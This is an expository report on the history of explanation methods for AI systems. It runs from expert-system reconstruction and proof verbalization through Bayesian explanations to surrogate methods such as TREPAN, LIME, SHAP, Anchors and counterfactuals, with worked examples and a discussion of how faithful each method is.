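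The freedom to find a different path is also the main argument for the method. Developers can choose whatever reasoning works best, even if users would not understand it, because the explainer can substitute a simpler approach. Wick points out that human experts also explain this way. They do not remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are good.

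That comparison is risky because Nisbett and Wilson's participants also filled gaps with plausible causes. Wick describes reconstruction as finding "plausible connections" between elements of the expert system's reasoning. Reconstruction may well make human explanations clearer and more informative, but this is not evidence that they report how the person reached the conclusion.

The loss of faithfulness is most serious when the program has a fault. If a bug leads to a correct diagnosis by accident, the second reasoner may find sound medical grounds for the diagnosis and hide the bug. If the diagnosis is wrong, the second reasoner may still find a chain connecting it to the data, since a patient's symptoms are often compatible with more than one disease. An engineer who wants to repair the program therefore still needs the trace. The loss depends on how closely the second reasoner must follow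 the program's original path. Having to preserve every step leaves it doing little more than translating the trace, but if it has to preserve only the data and the conclusion, it can give a reason the program never used.

A second reasoner is more useful as a check on the first. Wick proposes that an expert system could assign more confidence to a hypothesis if several different methods supported it. He also suggests that trying to justify rules the system had learned from experience might reveal overlooked exceptions, just as people notice mistakes when they explain a problem to someone else. This is a sensible use of reconstruction if the two reasoners do not share the same faulty knowledge, because the second then tests the conclusion without being presented as the way the first reached it.

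Wick, an advocate of treating explanation as a primary task for expert systems, reports that researchers argued heatedly over the idea at workshops in 1988 and 1990, but that most participants at a 1993 workshop supported it. Barzilay and colleagues, however, objected that Rex repeated much of the expert system's work, so whoever built the explainer had to reproduce reasoning that a specialist had already programmed.

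Their own solution was a compromise, built into the Security Assistant, a program that advises software engineers on protecting computer systems. As the program reasons, it also fills in a second, simpler representation designed for explanation. For example, its internal record of a defence links five items, including where the defence operates and which kinds of damage would defeat it, while the simpler representation may record only that the defence prevents a certain kind of damage. Because the program fills in both as it reasons, the explanation remains tied to what it found but omits some of the detail.

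### What convinced the auditors

Swartout and Clancey supported their methods mostly with printed examples, which don't show how users would respond. Ye and Johnson (1995) tested this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system provided traces of its reasoning, justifications for its conclusions, and explanations of its strategy. These three kinds of explanation closely match the distinctions Clancey had drawn.

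Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that traces alone leave out something users care about. But the sample was only 20 people, and auditors might behave differently with a program they used every day than with a simulated one.

The result also doesn't show that justifications helped the auditors judge the advice better. Acceptance would rise whether they had examined the reasons and found them sound or had stopped examining the advice. An experimenter could distinguish the two only by including bad advice and testing whether explanations made people more likely to reject it.

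The difference is crucial for Rex because its explanations can persuade without reporting the program's reasoning. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields are also the least likely to discover that a convincing justification has led them to accept a bad decision.

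## Putting proofs and probability calculations into words, 1976 to 2026

A theorem prover is a program that derives a conclusion from stated assumptions by fixed rules of logic. It can record every step it takes, so an explainer, unlike Rex, does not have to look elsewhere for reasons. But the record is long, and nobody designed it for readers. Felty and Miller (1987), in *Proof Explanation and Revision*, complained that usually only the experts who had built a prover could read its proofs, and that people generally threw the finished proofs away.

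### A refutation in eight steps

Many provers work by refutation. They add the denial of the conclusion to the assumptions and search for a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives an example in abstract letters, restated here with animals in a shelter. Every animal there is a cat or a dog, all cats are mammals, and all dogs are mammals. The program has to show that the shelter contains a mammal, so it assumes that an arbitrary animal, a, is not a mammal.

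| Step | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is a cat, or x is a dog | Assumption |
| 2 | x is not a cat, or x is a mammal | Assumption |
| 3 | x is not a dog, or x is a mammal | Assumption |
| 4 | a is not a mammal | Denial of the conclusion |
| 5 | a is not a cat | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 6 | a is a dog | Steps 1 and 5 |
| 7 | a is a mammal | Steps 3 and 6 |
| 8 | Contradiction | Steps 4 and 7 |

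The program uses a single rule, resolution. If one line contains a statement and another contains its denial, the rule cancels the pair and joins whatever is left. In steps 2 and 4, "is a mammal" cancels with "is not a mammal", which leaves "a is not a cat".

In prose, the refutation might read: "Suppose a is not a mammal. Then it is not a cat, because all cats are mammals, so it must be a dog. But all dogs are mammals, which contradicts the assumption." Most people would write something shorter: "Every animal here is a cat or a dog, and both are mammals." This also justifies the conclusion, but it does not describe how the program reached it.

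An explanation system must also select how much of the search to include. In the encyclopedia's brute-force run of the same problem, the program takes 21 steps and derives "a is a mammal" six times. Tracing back from the contradiction shows that only seven of those steps contributed to it. The other 14 are part of what the program did, but they don't help explain why the conclusion follows. For research problems, derivations can run to hundreds of thousands of steps.

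### Reading text off a proof object

Attempts to put such records into English go back to Daniel Chester's 1976 program EXPOUND. Huang (1993), in *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level*, calls it the first program to turn natural deduction proofs into natural language. Natural deduction is a style of logic that Gerhard Gentzen designed in the 1930s to resemble mathematicians' reasoning, with rules for arguing by cases or from a temporary assumption. EXPOUND put a proof's steps into a readable order and translated them one at a time with templates.

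In 1995 Coscoy, Kahn and Théry took a similar route with Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps a person build a proof and then checks it. A finished Coq proof is an expression in a small programming language. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, this expression proves that B follows from A together with "A implies B":

`fun (a : A) (f : A → B) => f a`

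*Coqatoo* (2017) describes their algorithm as generating text directly from such expressions. A translator of this kind has a phrase for each construction. The two inputs become "Assume A (a)" and "Assume that A implies B (f)", and the application of f to a becomes "From f and a we obtain B". A proof by induction gets headings for its base case and inductive case.

The text is faithful to the expression because the translator reads the same object that Coq checks. But it may not resemble what the person did, because Coq users usually type higher-level commands called tactics, from which Coq builds the expression. Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable explain in *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (1999) that Coscoy and his colleagues bypassed the tactics because a tactic may involve trial and error, or establish facts that the final proof does not need.

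The texts generated from Coq proofs were long because each low-level step generally produced a sentence, although Coscoy later merged neighbouring steps of the same form. Holland-Minkley and colleagues, working with another proof assistant, Nuprl, counted 674 primitive steps underneath a proof that took eight steps in tactics. The Coq text generator ran in two environments that nobody now maintains, and the last version of the newer one dates from 2003. Coqatoo was an attempt to bring the feature back.

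### Regrouping the steps

Huang (1994), in *PROVERB*, blamed the small steps of natural deduction. Most steps in a mathematics textbook apply a definition or a theorem, while natural deduction spells out the logic inside each application. Suppose b is in the set U, and U is a subset of F. A textbook proof goes directly to the conclusion that b is in F. A natural deduction proof starts from the general definition of a subset, applies it to these two sets, takes the needed half of the "if and only if", derives that everything in U is in F, and applies that to b to reach the same conclusion.

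Huang's program, PROVERB, has a finite set of shortcut rules for each definition and theorem. It works through a proof from the conclusion back towards the assumptions. At each statement, it looks for earlier statements from which a shortcut rule would give that statement directly. If it finds them, it removes the steps in between. One of Huang's examples is a proof that a group (a set with an operation such as addition) has the same unit element as any smaller group inside it. The unit element is the one that changes nothing, as 0 does in addition. PROVERB reduced the machine's 134-line proof to 15 steps, 11 of which applied a definition or theorem.

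The program then chose an order and wording, using planning methods related to those in the Explainable Expert Systems framework. When several steps could come next, it gave priority to one about the objects it had just mentioned. It also selected which reasons to leave out. In an example from Huang's *Planning Argumentative Texts*, it omits both the definition of a subset and the fact that U is a subset of F, and prints only "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F."

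Huang called this a reconstructive approach and compared it with Wick and Thompson's. But PROVERB was much more constrained than Rex, because its reconstruction was itself a proof that anyone could check. Deleting lines might hide an error in them, but if the remaining steps were valid, the conclusion would still be true, which is not guaranteed for an expert system's diagnosis.

The method did badly on indirect proofs, where most lines only work towards a contradiction. This is a problem because refutation provers argue this way. Huang and Fiedler, in *Proof Verbalization as an Application of NLG*, later reported that PROVERB did particularly well on examples of textbook size. Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy (2004), in *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs*, objected that it wrote at one fixed level of detail, which could be too advanced for a novice and too elementary for an expert. Their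 program, ClamNL, offered several versions of a proof by induction. It kept the parts they considered mathematically interesting, such as the induction variable and the two cases, and dropped axioms and routine steps.

### The smallest set of assumptions

A more drastic way to shorten a proof is to leave out the argument and list only the assumptions it needs. This has become common for ontologies, which are collections of logical statements, called axioms, about the categories in a subject. Ontology researchers call such a list a justification, a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this report. Kazakov and Skočovský, in *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution*, define it as a minimal subset of the axioms from which the conclusion follows, meaning that the conclusion would no longer follow if any axiom were removed from the subset.

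Suppose a hospital's ontology contains five axioms:

1. Every surgeon is a doctor.
2. Every doctor is an employee.
3. Every surgeon belongs to the theatre staff.
4. Everyone on the theatre staff is an employee.
5. Every doctor has a medical degree.

It follows that every surgeon is an employee. Axioms 1 and 2 are one justification for this conclusion, and axioms 3 and 4 are another. All four together also entail it, but they are not a justification because the set is not minimal.

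A program can find one justification by removing axioms one at a time and putting an axiom back whenever the conclusion no longer follows. If it starts with axiom 1, it ends with axioms 3 and 4, because the conclusion still follows from them after 1 and 2 are removed. If it starts with axiom 5 and works backwards, it ends with 1 and 2. The explanation the user sees therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which the program removes axioms, much as the lender's trace depended on which condition the programmer wrote first.

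That matters for debugging, a common use of justifications. Suppose the hospital has a visiting surgeon who is not an employee. An engineer who sees only the first justification might delete axiom 2, but the false conclusion would still follow from axioms 3 and 4. A repair has to break both justifications. But listing every justification can be impractical. A chain of ten inferences, each with two independent supports, has 2^10, or 1,024, justifications.

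Even a minimal list can contain irrelevant material. If axiom 1 had read "Every surgeon is a doctor and has a licence", the licence would appear in the justification without contributing to the conclusion. *Laconic and Precise Justifications in OWL* (Horridge, Parsia and Sattler) therefore defines "laconic" justifications, whose axioms have no superfluous parts. A short list can also be hard to understand, because the user still has to work out how its axioms lead to the conclusion. *Justification Based Explanation in Ontologies* (Horridge) notes that the reasons for a conclusion range from fairly simple to highly non-obvious.

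### When the reason is an absence

Some rules apply only when something is not known. In answer set programming, a person writes such rules and a solver finds sets of conclusions, called answer sets, that are consistent with the rules and supported by them. For example, given the rule "give penicillin if there is an infection and no known allergy" and the fact that there is an infection, the solver concludes "give penicillin". The explanation is that the infection is a given fact and no rule or fact supports an allergy.

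Explaining why something does not follow can be difficult because, as Gilbert (1989) points out in *Explanation and dialogue*, there are indefinitely many reasons, and most would seem irrelevant or contrived to a user. In this example it is enough to report that nothing in the program could establish an allergy. Where several rules could have done so, the explanation has to show how each failed.

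Answer sets can also involve a free choice. The rules "use drug A if not using drug B" and "use drug B if not using drug A" have two answer sets, one for each drug. If the solver returns drug A and a doctor asks why, the explanation from the first rule is that drug B is not in use. If she then asks why drug B is not in use, the explanation is that drug A is. To avoid circular reasoning, an explanation has to stop somewhere and label the absence of drug B as an assumption. A medical reason for preferring drug A might satisfy her more, but the program doesn't contain one.

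### Two explanations of a fever

The Stanford group doubted that a program using Bayes' theorem could explain itself by listing its calculations. Later researchers tried to get explanations from Bayesian networks, which represent a subject as variables, links between them, and the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, Lacave and Díez (2004) distinguish explaining the evidence, by finding what would account for it, from explaining the reasoning, by showing how the system reached its conclusion. Judea Pearl's "best explanation" accounts for the evidence with the most probable assignment of values to a set of variables.

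Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have an infection. Fever occurs in 90% of those with an infection and 15% of those without. A patient has a fever, so the network updates its probability of infection:

- infection and fever: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- no infection and fever: 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12
- infection, given fever: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.60

An account of the reasoning could be, "Fever is six times as likely with an infection as without one, so it raised the probability of infection from 20% to 60%." Lacave and Díez would also want the system to show how different evidence would have changed the result. Without a fever, the probability of infection would have fallen to 0.02 / 0.70, or about 3%.

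Now suppose that infections come in three equally common strains, and that fever is equally likely with each. Given the fever, infection with each strain has a probability of 20%, while "no infection" has a probability of 40%. "No infection" is therefore the most probable explanation, even though the patient has a 60% chance of having an infection. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor who took this explanation for the network's diagnosis would be misled.

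For larger networks, Lacave and Díez distinguish micro-level explanations, which justify the change in one variable by changes in its neighbours, from macro-level explanations, which follow the main paths from the evidence to the conclusion. The fever calculation is small enough for one explanation to do both. In a network with hundreds of variables, an explanation has to leave out most of the paths, so it can mislead even if every number in it is right.

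### A proof nobody can read

All these methods assume that something readable can be extracted from the record. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof that tests this assumption. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them sum to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. They asked whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, and showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

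Anyone with a computer can check the possible half from a list of 7,824 colours. For the impossible half, a solver ruled out all 2^7825 colourings by splitting the problem into cases and eliminating whole groups of them at a time. The resulting proof, which a separate program checked, took up almost 200 terabytes, or about 67 billion pages at 3,000 characters a page.

This proof is a certificate, a record from which a checker can establish that a conclusion is correct. It gives excellent grounds for believing the result, but it is not an explanation by this report's definition, because no person can read it. The researchers published a compressed 68-gigabyte version from which others could rebuild the whole proof, but that only made it easier to store. The only answer it gives to why the colouring fails at 7,825 and not at some larger number is that every case fails there, and there may be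 no shorter reason.

Certificates are now also used to check proofs by AI systems. Lean is a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step in the same way, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

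A valid Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. The manuscript's argument could also contain a mistake that the Lean proof avoids, so the theorem would be true but its explanation wrong. Neither document has to record how the model found the result.

### Does the prose match the proof?

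Holland-Minkley and colleagues wanted text faithful to the essential reasoning of a formal proof. To learn how people write such text, they asked nine participants to translate Nuprl proofs of basic facts about whole numbers into English, and collected 52 translations of 14 proofs. In 64% of the 280 matches between formal steps and English, one step corresponded to one sentence. The figure rose to 91% when they included matches of one step to two sentences or two steps to one sentence. They concluded that Nuprl's tactic steps are about the same size as the steps people use. However, the proofs came from a library written to be readable, and the percentages measure how much each sentence covered, not whether it was correct.

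Their program's output shows why that needs testing. The example uses subtraction that stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. The theorem is that subtracting b and then c gives the same result as subtracting b + c. The formal proof moves c inside a maximum using a lemma, an already proved result, about adding a number to a maximum. The English text omits this lemma and cites a different one, about regrouping nested maximums, for the resulting formula. Near the end of the formal proof, the assertion that c = 0 settles the last case. The text omits this too, and contains a maximum of only one number. The theorem is true and the formulas look right, so a reader could easily find the passage convincing.

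Alexoudi and colleagues did test ClamNL on readers, and both experts and non-experts found its proofs readable and similar to those in textbooks. They admit that they had too few participants for a representative sample. They asked about readability, level of detail and resemblance to textbooks, and an incorrect translation could do well on all three. A stricter test would give people only the English and ask them to rebuild the formal proof. With the Nuprl example, they would fail at the wrongly attributed step, because the regrouping lemma does not apply to the formula before it.

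## The 1990s to 2017: approximating a trained model with a simpler one

MYCIN, the theorem provers and the Digitalis Advisor all worked with statements that a person had written or could read. A neural network, by contrast, consists of connected units that do arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the units after it. The network's builders write only this arithmetic. The weights come from training, which usually starts with random values and adjusts them slightly, many thousands of times, to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers for a set of examples.

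This leaves no rules to read back. MYCIN used stored phrases to translate its rules into English, but no one can write such a phrase for a weight of 0.37, because its effect depends on the other weights. Having a guarantor might change the totals in dozens of units, and any of those units might also respond to income. A trace of the run would be accurate, but it would only list multiplications.

In his doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) called the models that neural networks learn "notoriously difficult to understand". He left the network unchanged and fitted a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network and that people can read in its place.

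### A decision tree grown from a network's outputs

Earlier rule-extraction programs often looked inside the network. They treated each internal unit as a switch and searched for combinations of inputs that would turn it on. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, point out that this assumes the units behave like switches. In their own earlier work, such programs typically produced too many rules for anyone to understand.

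Their program, TREPAN, published in 1996, needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It builds a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a classification. TREPAN runs the network on examples and labels them with the network's outputs, where an ordinary tree-growing program would use the right answers. It keeps the wrong outputs too, because the aim is to imitate the network.

At each point in the tree, TREPAN looks for the question that best separates the labels. The question can take the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?" For example, if a network had learned the lender's rule, the tree could reproduce it with two questions, "Is income high?" and then "Does the applicant have at least one of a clean record and a guarantor?"

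Ordinary tree-growing programs choose questions near the bottom of the tree badly because few training examples reach them. TREPAN generates more examples by drawing random values for each feature, matching how common they are in the training data and keeping only to values that fit the answers leading to that branch. It then runs the network on each new example. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

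TREPAN then extends the branch that could most increase fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree gives the same output as the network. It estimates the possible gain by multiplying the share of all inputs that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 40% of the inputs and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, so TREPAN would extend it before a branch with 5% of the inputs and 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025. In the experiments, it stopped at 15 questions, or earlier if every branch almost certainly led to a single class.

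Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on examples that neither the network nor TREPAN had used. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. The second task involved promoters, which are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
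| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, averaging 10 questions for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

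The fidelity figures need a baseline, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. On the voting task, a network and a tree with these accuracies would agree on about 84% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated, so 95.9% is good evidence that the tree had copied the network's mistakes too. On promoters, the baseline is about 81%, so the measured 85.7% is much weaker evidence of copying.

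Moore and Paris had used "fidelity" to mean faithfulness to a system's reasoning, but TREPAN's fidelity compares only outputs. Suppose everyone with a high income in the test data also has a long employment history, and everyone else has a short one. A tree that uses employment history would then have the same fidelity as one that uses income, even if employment history had no effect on the network's output. TREPAN reduces this risk while building the tree by making up examples, drawing each feature's value separately. Some invented applicants would have high incomes and short employment histories, and the network's outputs for them would show which feature mattered. But separate draws can also produce combinations that never occur, and the tree may use its few splits on them.

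Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) had proposed criteria for comparing such methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. *Understanding the data* summarises their four measures of rule quality as fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. The survey also classified methods by the kinds of rules they can express and by "translucency", the degree to which they use the network's internals. TREPAN is at the opaque end of that scale.

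The criteria can conflict. Craven and Shavlik note that a tree may have to be very large to match a network closely, so TREPAN lets the user limit the tree's size. High fidelity on a sample also does not guarantee that a rule always holds. Thrun's method in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* can verify that a rule agrees with the network, but Craven and Shavlik object that it has no way to search for a concise set of rules.

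### LIME: a simple model around one case

A tree of 15 questions cannot describe everything that a large image classifier does. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) therefore introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a surrogate that only has to match the model's outputs for inputs similar to the one whose output is being explained.

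For a text classifier, LIME works as follows:

1. It represents the text as a list of the words it contains, each marked as present.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random sets of words, and runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that falls as the copy becomes less similar to the original.
4. It selects a small number of words, K, and finds the score for each word that makes the sum of the scores match the classifier's outputs as closely as possible, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.

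For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out random patches. The scores are an attribution, a set of numbers saying how much each input feature contributed to the output. Formally, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, g is a candidate surrogate, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the version above, the penalty is infinite for any surrogate with more than K words. L adds up the squared errors, π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², over all the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

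The choice of σ can change the explanation. Suppose LIME explains the lender's approval using all eight combinations of the three features, and halves a combination's weight for each feature removed. The scores are then 0.89 for income and 0.22 each for the clean record and the guarantor. If each removal instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the scores become 0.99, 0.08 and 0.08. This smaller neighbourhood consists mostly of applicants who differ from her in one feature, and the only single difference that changes the decision is the loss of income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes this as a three-way trade-off between how closely the simple model fits, how easy it is to understand, and how large an area it covers.

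Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models for which they already knew which words were used. These were decision trees and simple linear models, trained to classify reviews of books and DVDs using no more than ten words for any review. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the words the models had used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to those models, but it cannot establish that LIME does as well on a network when nobody knows which words it used.

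Their best-known experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the other two were a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky.

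Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. LIME's explanation of the husky mistake highlighted the snow. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

The rise from 12 to 25 matters more than the fall in trust. The model was bad, so anything that made the students more suspicious would have looked like a success on the trust question. The study didn't include a good classifier, so it couldn't show whether the students would have kept trusting one. It also had no comparison group that looked at the same ten photographs twice without explanations. Some students in such a group might have noticed the snow the second time.

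An earlier example in the same paper involved a fault that the researchers had not planted. A classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist messages in an online discussion archive was 94% accurate on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about religion from outside the archive.

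Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some models are too irregular for a linear surrogate to approximate well, even close to the original input. They also note that highlighting patches of an image cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the surrogate introduces its own uncertainty, which a list of scores does not show.

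### Shapley values: dividing the credit

LIME's scores don't always add up to the output they explain. With the first set of weights above, the lender's approval has a value of 1, but the surrogate predicts slightly more than 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, addressed this with Shapley values, which are the shares each player receives when a method from game theory divides a payout they earned together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already explained classifiers this way in 2010.

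The method needs a value v(S) for every set of features S, namely the model's output when only the features in S are known. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and crediting each with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For a feature i, out of n features in total, the average is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

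where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The lender's program must be given values for the features that are still unknown. One option is to set them to "absent", meaning a low income, a bad record or no guarantor. Another is to average the output over both possible values of each feature, treating them as equally likely.

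| Known features | v(S) if unknown features are absent | v(S) if unknown features are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3/8 |
| Income | 0 | 3/4 |
| Record | 0 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1/2 |
| Income and record | 1 | 1 |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Record and guarantor | 0 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If unknown features are treated as absent, the clean record changes the output only when income is known and the guarantor is not. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so the record gets 1/6. The guarantor gets 1/6 for the same reason. In the other four orders, income changes the output from 0 to 1, so it gets 2/3.

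Averaging over the unknown features gives a starting value of 3/8, because three of the eight possible applicants get a loan. Income adds 3/8 if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 1/2 otherwise. Its score is therefore 1/3 × 3/8 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 11/24. The record adds 1/8 if it comes first, 1/4 if it comes straight after income, and nothing once the guarantor is known. Its score is therefore 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the guarantor's score is the same. The three scores add up to 5/8, which is the difference between the starting value and 1, the value for approval.

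Lundberg and Lee prove that, once someone has decided how to treat unknown features, Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output for this input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

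These are reasonable requirements for dividing credit, but they don't determine what the credit means. The applicant would still get the loan if she lost only her clean record, yet the record has a positive score in both calculations because the scores reflect hypothetical cases that leave out the guarantor. Reading 1/6 as the effect of losing the clean record would therefore be wrong for this applicant.

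### The starting point is a choice

Both calculations are correct for the same program and the same applicant, but the first compares her with someone who has none of the three advantages, and the second compares her with an average over all possible applicants. A calculation could also compare her with the neighbour or the colleague from the first section, by giving unknown features that person's values.

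| Compared with | Starting value | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no advantages | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The average over possible applicants | 3/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| A neighbour with a low income, a clean record and a guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A colleague with a high income, a bad record and no guarantor | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The starting point therefore acts as the foil in a contrastive question, and if an attribution doesn't state it, the reader has to guess what the comparison was. Lundberg and Lee mention that in DeepLIFT, an earlier method, the user chooses the reference value. Their own method, SHAP, starts from the model's expected output when no feature values are known.

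SHAP's definition has a further problem when features are related. It sets v(S) to the model's expected output given the features in S, so a known feature can affect the expected values of unknown ones. Suppose the lender's form also asks about employment history, which the program ignores, and that only people with high incomes have long histories. Learning that the applicant has a long history then reveals that her income is high, which raises the expected output. Under the averaged calculation, income and employment history would get 7/32 each. These values correctly describe what each fact reveals about the likely decision, but treating them as an account of what the program used would repeat the false story that it used employment history.

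Treating features as independent avoids this, because employment history then gets a value of zero. Lundberg and Lee offer independence as an optional assumption that simplifies the calculation. However, the program then has to process unlikely combinations of features, as with TREPAN's invented examples.

The calculation needs simplifying because each extra feature doubles the number of sets, and thirty features have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, which means no known method is fast in every case. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by running LIME's regression with different weights. It gives infinite weight to the combination with every feature and the one with none, which forces the scores to add up correctly. A later version, Tree SHAP, is for models built from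 decision trees.

Lundberg and Lee also report that SHAP matched human intuition better than several other methods in user studies. This is evidence that SHAP's explanations are plausible, but any argument that they are faithful has to rely on the three properties and a suitable choice of v(S).

### Anchors: conditions that are enough

A list of scores does not show which other inputs the explanation applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give an example from LIME, their earlier method. LIME gives "not" a positive score in one film review because the review says "not bad". A reader might expect "not" to count in favour of a film in other reviews too, but in "not good" it counts against the film.

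An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. For example, if a review contains "not" and "bad", the model will call it positive. A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it for which the model's prediction stays the same. An anchor's precision must meet a chosen threshold, set at 95%. A rule's coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. Among rules that are precise enough, the method looks for the one with the most coverage.

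For the approved applicant, "income is high" has a precision of only 75% if the other features are equally likely to be present or absent. Adding "credit record is clean" raises the precision to 100%, with a coverage of 25%. "Income is high and there is a guarantor" has the same precision and coverage, so the method could return either. Like the lender's trace, an anchor can leave out a condition that would have worked equally well.

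Checking every possible rule is impractical, so the program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. When it is hard to tell which candidates are better, it runs the model on more altered inputs. The resulting anchors can show what a model relies on. For a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the conditions in one anchor included being male, black and unmarried.

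Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what models would do with new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. For a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, the students' predictions were 100% correct after one anchor and 68.3% correct after one LIME explanation. But they made predictions for only 43.1% of the cases with the anchor, compared with 89.2% with LIME. Much of the benefit came from knowing when the anchor did not apply. After a second explanation of the same model, the students' predictions were slightly more precise with LIME (89.9%) than with anchors (87.4%).

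Anchors are least useful when a decision is close. The income model gave one man a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. The anchor was precise but applied to hardly anyone else.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest different outcome

An anchor lists the facts that were enough for an applicant to be approved. A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without requiring companies to reveal how their models work. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, mentions explaining a decision only once,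 in a passage that is not legally binding.

To find a counterfactual, they reverse the usual direction of training. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the example, x, until the model gives the desired output, y′. The new example x′ is the solution to

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because a search can settle on a solution that is best only in its immediate area.

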